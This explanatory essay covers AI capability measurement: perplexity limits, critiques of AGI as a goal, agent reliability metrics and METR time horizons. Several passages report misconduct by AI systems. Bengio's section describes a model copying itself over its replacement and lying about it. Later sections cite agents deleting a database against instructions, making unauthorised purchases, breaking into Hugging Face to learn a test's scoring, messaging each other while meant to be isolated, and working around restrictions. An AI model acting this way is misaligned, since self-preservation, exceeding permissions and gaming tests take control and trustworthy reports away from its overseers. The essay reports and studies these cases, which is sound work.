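In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic needed such a measure because they were discussing how to slow the development of the most capable AI, and limiting capability requires measuring it. On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed a number called perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

Language models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how well they do this on text they haven't seen. Suppose a text continues with three tokens, to which a model had given probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, and its cube root, 1/4, is the typical probability. Perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would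 have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. For *N* tokens the formula is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. It is 1.39 for a perplexity of 4, 0.69 for a perplexity of 2, and 0 for perfect prediction.

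KIberblick reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a private set of OpenAI's code, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that solved long-open mathematical problems about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

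Such a limit has advantages over "no AGI until it is safe". Nobody has to define intelligence or choose a list of human abilities. Labs have also used the same measure of prediction for years, while benchmarks become obsolete once models get nearly everything right. There is some evidence that this measure tracks ability. Du et al. (2024) found that models of different sizes with the same loss performed equally well on other tasks, and that some abilities stayed at the level of random guessing until loss fell below a threshold. But the models in that study shared the same training text, tokenization and architecture, which competing labs' models do not.

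Anthropic's chief science officer answered on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to using it as the basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, among other things. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used, which compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities:

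| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed the same problem in OpenAI's graph, where pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Anyone watching only perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

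Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast as they did for the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that also held for the leading labs, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, particularly if the limit led labs to put all their effort into the later stages of training. Kaplan also worries about that shift, because heavier reinforcement learning may make models less safe. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that labs could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

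Labs could also game a perplexity limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model could surely be extremely capable without using the letter Z. If one token in a hundred contained a Z, and the model gave each of those a probability of one in a billion, a loss of 0.76 would rise to about 0.96, close to that of GPT-3.5. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, though worse than other ways of slowing down.

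Labs can also get different scores without cheating. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. If one model treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on the word is 16. If the other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, although its prediction is no better. Davidmanheim (2026) writes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit that ignored this difference would stop Anthropic first. OpenAI employees replied that the difference is easy to adjust for, and it is, for instance by averaging over characters instead of tokens. The labs would still need to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

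Pachocki acknowledged several of these problems, including that perplexity misses advances made after pretraining. He also noted that nobody knows how low loss can go, since some of what people write is unpredictable. Without knowing that, nobody could say how big a step the limit allowed, even though the limit itself would be exact. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss were 0.65, but only about an eighth if it were 0.30.

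Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measurements: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the labs would check the results. The capability score has some of the faults of the AGI frameworks, because somebody has to choose its benchmarks. Anthropic's version uses hundreds, most of them private, and hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, warns that its scores aren't directly comparable with those of the public index it is based on. The other two measurements are much closer to what Toner asked for. The danger of a model that can evade its monitors is easy to explain, whether or not the model is generally intelligent. Pachocki, by contrast, avoided the word AGI but was still trying to measure much the same thing when he recommended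 perplexity as "a shared benchmark for general intelligence".

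## The case that AGI was never a good goal

Helen Toner thinks the term "AGI" was useful for years but would now retire it. Other critics think labs should never have aimed at AGI, however carefully it is defined. Their reasons differ, though people often conflate them. Some say the goal leads to bad research, and some say it mainly serves those who want money and power. Others would prefer specialised systems, or systems with no goals of their own. Still others think little would change on the day AGI arrived. One can accept any of these arguments and reject the rest. Gary Marcus, for example, believes AGI could change the world but thinks it is the wrong goal to pursue now.

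### The effect on research

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers already had trouble choosing good goals and that talk of AGI makes it worse. The paper describes six traps that make it harder to choose good goals.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use one word for different goals and think they agree | Journalists repeat claims about AGI without asking which definition applies |
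| Supercharging bad science | Vague goals lead to claims that no experiment could refute | Researchers call a model's skill at linking objects to their context "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat a choice of values as a technical matter | Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence |
| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives select a goal that has little merit | Labs chase top benchmark scores |
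| Generality debt | Researchers appeal to "generality" to put off hard decisions | Papers praise generality, which has at least eight meanings, without defining it |
| Normalized exclusion | A few well-funded groups set goals for everyone | Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly tied AGI to $100 billion in profits |

The trap of bad science is the easiest to see in practice. Suppose a lab reports that its new model scores higher on a reasoning test and calls this progress toward AGI. The lab could have said the same about a higher score on almost any other test, so no result would have counted against the claim. If the lab had instead predicted that the model would still answer 90% of a set of legal questions correctly after someone reworded them, a test could have shown the prediction to be wrong.

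It is harder to show that AGI makes these problems worse. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue for this mostly from examples, and one of their best examples counts against it. For decades researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's models, while industry invested in expert systems, which follow hand-written rules. The field made this serious mistake about goals before almost anyone had heard the term AGI.

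They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many at once, and let more people help choose them, including users, experts from other fields and the workers who label data. They admit that someone might develop an account of AGI that avoids the traps, and they credit Morris and colleagues' levels with avoiding the illusion of consensus. But they think AGI appeals to people as a goal mostly because people want one grand vision for the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also doubt that a careful definition can remove the term's associations with utopia and doom.

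A vague goal can still organise useful work. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that Jasmine Sun sees AGI as an aspiration for the field, not a technical milestone. Goertzel's circle used the word in roughly that way in 2002, and the aspiration led some of them to work on learning in general when most of the field was building narrow programs. Medicine also has a disputed goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves note that "health", like intelligence, involves judgments about what is desirable, yet a drug trial can still measure whether patients live longer. AI researchers could likewise run exact experiments while keeping a vague ambition.

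This meets the demand for specific goals better than it meets the demand for many goals, which is partly about resources. If most of the world's AI computing power goes to one approach, the others will get little, however well anyone designs the experiments. But if the field insists on having an overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would accept "supporting and benefiting human beings". That is even vaguer than AGI, and OpenAI already promises in its Charter that AGI will benefit all of humanity.

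### Who gains from the word

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that AGI refers to no particular technology, which lets its promoters promise whatever suits them. They open with the January 2025 launch of Stargate, a huge plan to build AI infrastructure, where Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, stood with President Trump and promised that AGI was coming "very, very soon". They say such promises attract private investment, public money and lighter regulation, and give leaders an excuse to neglect problems that people have today.

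One of their most telling examples is Eric Schmidt's argument that we needn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. This would mean accepting certain emissions for the sake of an uncertain solution. They also say that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that the promise of imminent AGI skews debates about how AI is affecting society.

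These examples show that powerful people benefit from talk of AGI, but they don't show that the term itself gives them that benefit. In another of Hanna and Bender's examples, Governor Gavin Newsom of California suggested technological fixes for traffic and homelessness, but he was talking about AI in general. Mark Zuckerberg kept spending after he switched to the term "superintelligence". A goal can also be good even if people pursue it for selfish reasons, as when drug companies make money from vaccines that work.

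Much therefore depends on whether the promises are empty. Hanna and Bender describe chatbots as programs that are good at one thing, predicting words from other words, and doubt that such a program can do important scientific work. Their doubt has aged badly, because in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) announced the proof in a post ironically titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, using a phrase from a 2021 paper that Bender co-wrote.

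The philosopher Jonathan Rowson's objection to AGI as a goal would apply even if the machines worked. In *AGI*, Rowson (2026) doubts that many of the world's major problems come from a lack of intelligence, with the possible exception of medicine. He blames greed, warmongering, perverse incentives and delusion, which more intelligence is more likely to amplify than to cure. "The problem with Satan is not that he has a low IQ," he writes. Rowson may underrate how often a discovery makes good behaviour easier. People burn less coal when solar power is cheaper, even if they are no less greedy. But a lab that promises to end poverty needs to explain why more intelligence would end it when existing wealth has not.

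### Specialists or generalists

In October 2025 Marcus argued in the New York Times that AI companies should stop concentrating on one-size-fits-all systems and build tools for particular problems in science, medicine, technology and education. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, he takes his examples of success from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and Google DeepMind. He cited a study in which 95% of companies that ran AI pilots found little or no return. That figure alone doesn't show that specialised tools would have done better, since a pilot can also fail because the company chose the wrong job for it. The essay came out on the same day as Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, which Marcus co-signed. The two positions are compatible, because he said only that AGI was the wrong goal "at least for now" and that language models were the wrong way to get there.

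Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who was then leaving Meta, went much further that December. He said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that his favourite example is chess, at which "we suck" because our brains can't search enough possible moves. Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a brain is general because, like Turing's idealised computer, it could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also thought it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

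LeCun and three colleagues developed his side of the argument into a paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They write that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. In reply to Hassabis, they argue that people, with their limited time and memory, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

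Neither sense of "general" makes a useful target. Hassabis's standard is too easy, because even an old home computer could run any program if it had unlimited time and memory. No finite machine could meet the standard LeCun attacks, which is to be good at every possible problem. Few people who work on AGI are aiming for that; they want breadth across the problems that matter to people, and the two men are closer on this than their exchange suggests. Fortune (2026) reports that both said at Davos a month later that today's language models were not a path to human-level intelligence. But The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that by May Hassabis thought AGI was possible within five years.

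Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. Suppose a program sees two 0s and must predict whether the next digit is 0 or 1. If every sequence is equally likely, the program will be right half the time whatever rule it follows. But real problems share language, physics and logic, so they are not a random sample of possible problems, and a broad system can do better by learning what they have in common. Engineers used to build separate programs for translating, summarising and answering questions, and a single language model now does all three, usually better.

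Specialised systems still outperform general ones at some tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, and argue that a system that has to fold proteins and also fold laundry will be worse at each than a system built for that task alone. They make an exception for a general system with specialised parts, such as a model that sends each input to a different subset of its components, but to a user that is still a general system. A general system can also use a separate specialised program, as in Kapoor and Narayanan's example of an agent that plays superhuman chess by downloading a chess program.

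They propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that could learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns, much as Chollet would. Their definition drops the word "general" but requires more breadth than most definitions of AGI do. They fault OpenAI's definition because nobody could assess it, yet they don't specify what makes a task useful.

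### What the mathematical proofs change

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is a good test of these arguments because Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes emails and repairs software. Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof was 17.4 million lines long and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

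Goldfeder and colleagues repeat an argument of LeCun's that should have made this nearly impossible. If a language model has a chance *e* of going wrong at each step, and a single mistake ruins the result, then its chance of getting *n* steps right is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With one error per million lines, a proof of 17.4 million lines would be entirely correct about once in 36 million attempts. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. But Lean rejects invalid steps and the model can try again, so its mistakes don't accumulate.

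Marcus responded within two days, and his argument relies heavily on this checking. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it means AGI has arrived. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months. He and Claude also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that hundreds of people or more had written for Lean. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which led to little else.

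The point about checking is persuasive, but the comparison with Deep Blue isn't. IBM built Deep Blue to play chess, and it could do nothing else, whereas nobody built Claude to prove theorems about prime numbers. If anything, the proof counts against Marcus's 2025 advice to concentrate on specialised systems, although it combined a general model with a specialised checker and so gives each side some support. Marcus also complained that the proof was hardly elegant. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines within a week, though a shorter proof can still be hard to learn from.

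Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, also starts from the fact that mathematical results can be checked, but he draws the opposite conclusion to Marcus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his view that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. Yudkowsky and Marcus disagree mainly about how much of the world can be checked the way mathematics can.

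### Intelligence without goals

Yoshua Bengio, whom Marcus cites as an ally, objects to giving AI systems goals of their own rather than to making them broad. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) argues that an AI system can do deliberate, large-scale harm only if it has both the ability and the intention. Competition between companies and countries will probably keep abilities growing, so he would remove the intention by building systems without goals. His evidence that agents can acquire unwanted goals includes an Apollo Research experiment in which a model read that a new version would replace it, copied itself over the new version, and then told the people in charge that it didn't know what had happened. The researchers had set up the situation, but they hadn't asked the model to preserve itself.

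Bengio calls his alternative a Scientist AI. Today's models learn first to imitate human writing and then to please people, which he compares to training an actor. A Scientist AI would instead learn to explain what it reads, as a psychologist might. If an applicant said "I agree with you" in a job interview, the system would record that the applicant *said* so, which is true whether or not the applicant meant it. It would then estimate how likely each explanation is, such as real agreement or wanting the job. It would answer people's questions with probabilities.

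The Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for ordinary agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would harm someone. The software would block the action if that chance was too high. Predicting harm doesn't require having goals, so Bengio thinks the Scientist AI would have no reason to deceive people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper he co-wrote, also proposes using such systems to speed up scientific research, including AI safety research.

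Bengio admits that it's "not obvious we can do that". Even if it works, the most likely result is many agents with better safeguards, because companies want systems that finish jobs. Others would keep the agents and aim to make them reliable. Bengio also accepts that people could use a goalless system to dominate others. A system that can foresee the consequences of almost any action has to understand almost everything, so it might well meet the definition of AGI that he co-signed with Hendrycks. His proposal rejects the "highly autonomous" part of the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which is a narrower position than rejecting AGI.

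### Would anything happen when AGI arrived?

Kapoor and Narayanan also separate what a system can do from how much power people give it, but they draw a calmer conclusion. They argue that the atomic bomb made sense as a goal because everyone could see when it worked and its effects were immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI. Technologies change the economy only as people adopt them, which took decades for electricity, computers and the internet. Adoption is slow because firms have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise, and lawmakers have to write rules. Even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year, and it transformed the world because it lasted so long.

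They argue that testing a system alone in a laboratory therefore can't show whether it outperforms people at most paid work. For instance, whether AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether we would let it run large experiments on patients. So a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

They have since clarified that their argument concerns the economy, not every danger. In posts of May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) still expected slow effects on jobs, but noted that an attacker can do harm with a new capability right away, without waiting for firms to adopt it. A new capability could therefore have sudden effects, at least in cyberattacks. How much harm follows depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more, and they want governments to invest in defences. They also acknowledged growing evidence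 that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

Those posts came before the autumn's proofs, but the proofs fit easily with Kapoor and Narayanan's theory, which distinguishes AI's capabilities from its effects on the economy. In their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, they found it strange that people had come to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing. By the same reasoning, one spectacular success shouldn't make people reject their view. Sudden, widespread job losses would be a fairer test, because their theory predicts that these won't happen.

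AI research is a harder case for them because adoption there needn't be slow. A lab that builds a better research assistant can start using it the same day, without waiting for regulators or customers. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, based on its progress in mathematics and other fields with checkable answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, reports that Anthropic has warned investors it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. METR attributes about 80% of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI's help with writing code. On a simple reading, the pace would have risen by only about 20% without that help.

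Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned that estimate and was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Salvaggio, who also co-wrote the paper on the six traps, has reason to be suspicious, although a company that warns investors about a risk may simply be protecting itself from lawsuits. Narayanan is doubtful because he thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can progress. Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* discusses systems such as driverless cars, which have to learn from failures on real roads. That would slow the spread of AI into physical work much more than it would slow a program that tests other programs.

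Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in 2025 that they could be wrong about this, and that self-improving AI might bring sudden changes even if most of the economy adopted it slowly. They asked for early warning systems, but thought definitions of AGI were no use for this. Patel's forecast supports them on that point. An AI could take over designing better AI while still unable to cook or drive. Another could get full marks in all ten of Hendrycks's domains without speeding up research much, if the lab had run out of chips.

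## The case for asking whether agents can be trusted

Kapoor and Narayanan don't think an announcement of AGI would give anyone a reason to act differently, and in 2026 they turned to a question that might. In a newsletter post, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, ask readers to imagine hearing about a new agent that makes purchases, writes code or deals with customers on their behalf. "Should you trust it?" they ask. An argument for asking this instead of asking about AGI runs as follows:

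1. People have to decide which jobs to delegate to AI agents and how closely to supervise them.
2. Those decisions depend on whether an agent does the job consistently, stays within what its user authorised, and works in a way that people can check.
3. A verdict on whether the agent is AGI settles none of these.
4. So whether an agent is trustworthy is a better question than whether it is AGI.

The third premise is easy to accept for most definitions of AGI. Even if experts certified a model as AGI, a hospital that wanted it to order drugs would still need to know how often it got a dose wrong, whether it ordered things nobody had asked for, and whether a pharmacist could reconstruct what it had done. The step to the conclusion is weaker, because the premises show only that trust is the better question for someone deciding what to delegate. Forecasters and regulators have other decisions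 to make.

Few writers set out all four steps in one place. Kapoor and Narayanan come closest. They argued in 2025 that AGI is not a milestone and in 2026 that reliability needs its own measurements. Others defend the first two premises without mentioning AGI. Kevin Kelly writes in The Technium's *The Trust Quotient (TQ)* that "wherever there is autonomy, trust must follow," and compares delegating to an AI with raising children to go off on their own. *Trustworthy Agents*, from the software security organisation OWASP, calls distrust the biggest obstacle to the adoption of agents, because they are opaque and sometimes ignore instructions. Div Garg, who runs the startup AGI Inc., also told TechTarget in an interview that trust is the biggest barrier.

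### Measuring reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed attempt to measure part of this. It starts from agents that seemed capable in testing and then failed in use. For example, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. An average success rate doesn't distinguish a harmless formatting error from a deleted database, so the paper borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divides them into twelve metrics.

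| Dimension | What they tested | What they found in recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, take similar steps and cost about the same | Modest, and often lower in larger models |
| Robustness | Whether success survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | High for faults and formats, uneven for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's confidence matches its results | Better overall, but agents often can't pick out their own failures |
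| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows | Fewer violations, most often wrong charges or refunds |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, the agent works in airline customer service and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed data formats, and made tools fail 20% of the time.

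They score the consistency of outcomes with a simple formula:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat{p}_t - 1\right)^2$$

Here *T* is the number of tasks and *p̂* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a given task. Suppose an agent receives the same refund request five times and handles it correctly three times. Then *p̂* is 0.6 and the score for that task is 0.04. Four successes would score 0.36 and five would score 1. Five failures would also score 1, because the formula measures only how consistently the agent gets the same result. An early version of the paper mistakenly gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed, so the consistency figures that first circulated were too low.

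Predictability combines calibration and discrimination. A calibrated agent succeeds 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. An agent with good discrimination is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. If an agent succeeds at 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which fifth of the work to check. Calibration has improved noticeably. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it worsened in some of the newest models. On the leaderboard in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the agent with the highest accuracy, 80%, scores 0.54 for discrimination, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

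Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability. The leaderboard partly supports this. From the lowest-ranked agent to the highest, accuracy rises from 17% to 75%, while the overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, rises from 0.69 to 0.87. About three quarters of that increase comes from predictability, whose measure depends partly on accuracy. An agent that always claimed to be certain would get a predictability score equal to its success rate. Consistency rises only from 0.72 to 0.82. Robustness barely changes, but the lowest-ranked agent already scores above 0.9, and this limited room to improve makes the overall gain look smaller. Comparing new models with the ones they replaced gives better evidence. Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are more accurate than their predecessors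 but no more reliable on GAIA.

Two benchmarks can't represent all the work people might delegate. The researchers also used only one harness per benchmark and relied on a language model to judge safety violations. They tested none of the models released in the autumn of 2026, so their results don't show how reliable GPT-6 Astra is.

### How small failure rates add up

Long jobs make even a good success rate look poor. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting 100 steps right is

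$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

An agent that does a task correctly 90% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of doing it correctly eight times in a row. To finish a 100-step job 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

This is the same calculation LeCun made about long proofs, and it has the same weakness, because an agent that tests its code and repairs what it broke will do much better than the formula predicts.

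The assumption about independence also fails when tasks differ in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, so that its average was 50%. If every attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would succeed at the same task eight times in a row only 0.4% of the time. But about a third of the tasks are ones it always gets right, so for a task picked at random the figure would be about 33%.

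An employer who could tell which tasks belonged to that third could delegate them with little supervision. One who couldn't would have to check everything, although the agent and its average would be the same. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar point about two agents with equal accuracy, one that always fails at the same tasks and another that fails at different ones each time. Two agents on their leaderboard come close to this example. One has 50% accuracy and a reliability score of 0.80, and the other has 53% accuracy and a reliability score of 0.73.

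### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons show how the length of task one can hand to an agent depends on how reliable the agent must be. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the human time at which it is 80%. Both measure task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone.

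The first two rows below are from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread that relays METR's results. The third is from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |

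Across these three models, the 50% horizon tripled and the 80% horizon grew by about a third. Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of finishing a job that took most of a workday, but users who wanted an 80% chance had to keep jobs under half an hour.

Later models can do much longer tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, recent models including GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Headlines about such figures normally refer to the 50% horizon, so "a week's work" doesn't mean that a model will usually finish a week's work.

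Whether 50% is good enough depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a job takes a person *T* hours, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, checking its work takes *c* hours, and the person redoes the job whenever the agent fails. Delegating costs *c* + (1 − *p*)*T* hours on average, which is less than *T* as long as

$$c < pT$$

For a five-hour job with a 50% success rate, delegation saves time if checking takes under two and a half hours. If a ten-minute set of tests is enough to check the work, delegation saves more than two hours on average. If the only way to check a legal opinion is to repeat the research, delegation wastes time even at an 80% success rate. The calculation assumes that the check catches every failure before it does damage, which is why a success rate that is fine for drafting code would be alarming for ordering drugs. Rabanser and colleagues credit human review for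 the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. They think an agent whose output no one reviews has to be reliable before it is deployed.

A hospital would want a horizon for 99% or better, and METR doesn't publish one. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. The fitted curve is no substitute. It has the form

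$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two horizons for Opus 4.5 imply a *β* of about 0.58, which puts its 99% horizon at seven seconds. The same calculation gives about half a minute for GPT-5, the older and weaker model. It's unlikely that GPT-5 was really four times better at this level. More probably, one shouldn't extend the curve that far.

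Even the published figures are less exact than they look. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. According to the forum commenter tdko, the correction also raised the 80% horizons a little, so the gap in the table above is probably somewhat too wide. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. All three 80% horizons in the table are near the top of that two-to-30-minute range, which may be part of the reason they grew so slowly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty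 about how long the tasks take humans could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed their doubling rate by less than 10%. METR expects horizons at reliability levels above 80% to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

An agent that can be trusted with one kind of work can't necessarily be trusted with another. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons were similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

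METR's update of November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore looked beyond tasks that a computer can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Three days earlier, the research group Epoch AI had published a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Hong tested six models on tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Tasks like these also take the longest to check, because the checker needs the judgment that the agent lacks.

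### Staying within bounds

An agent can complete a task in a way that makes it untrustworthy. When the Princeton researchers audited their harness for GAIA, they found many cases in which an agent, without being told to, had gone straight to a website that hosted the answers. The harness had allowed this, and the researchers have since blocked it.

More serious cases occurred inside the frontier labs in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) says they did this to get the answers, but METR investigated in August and concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. METR also found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the break-in. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating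 unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

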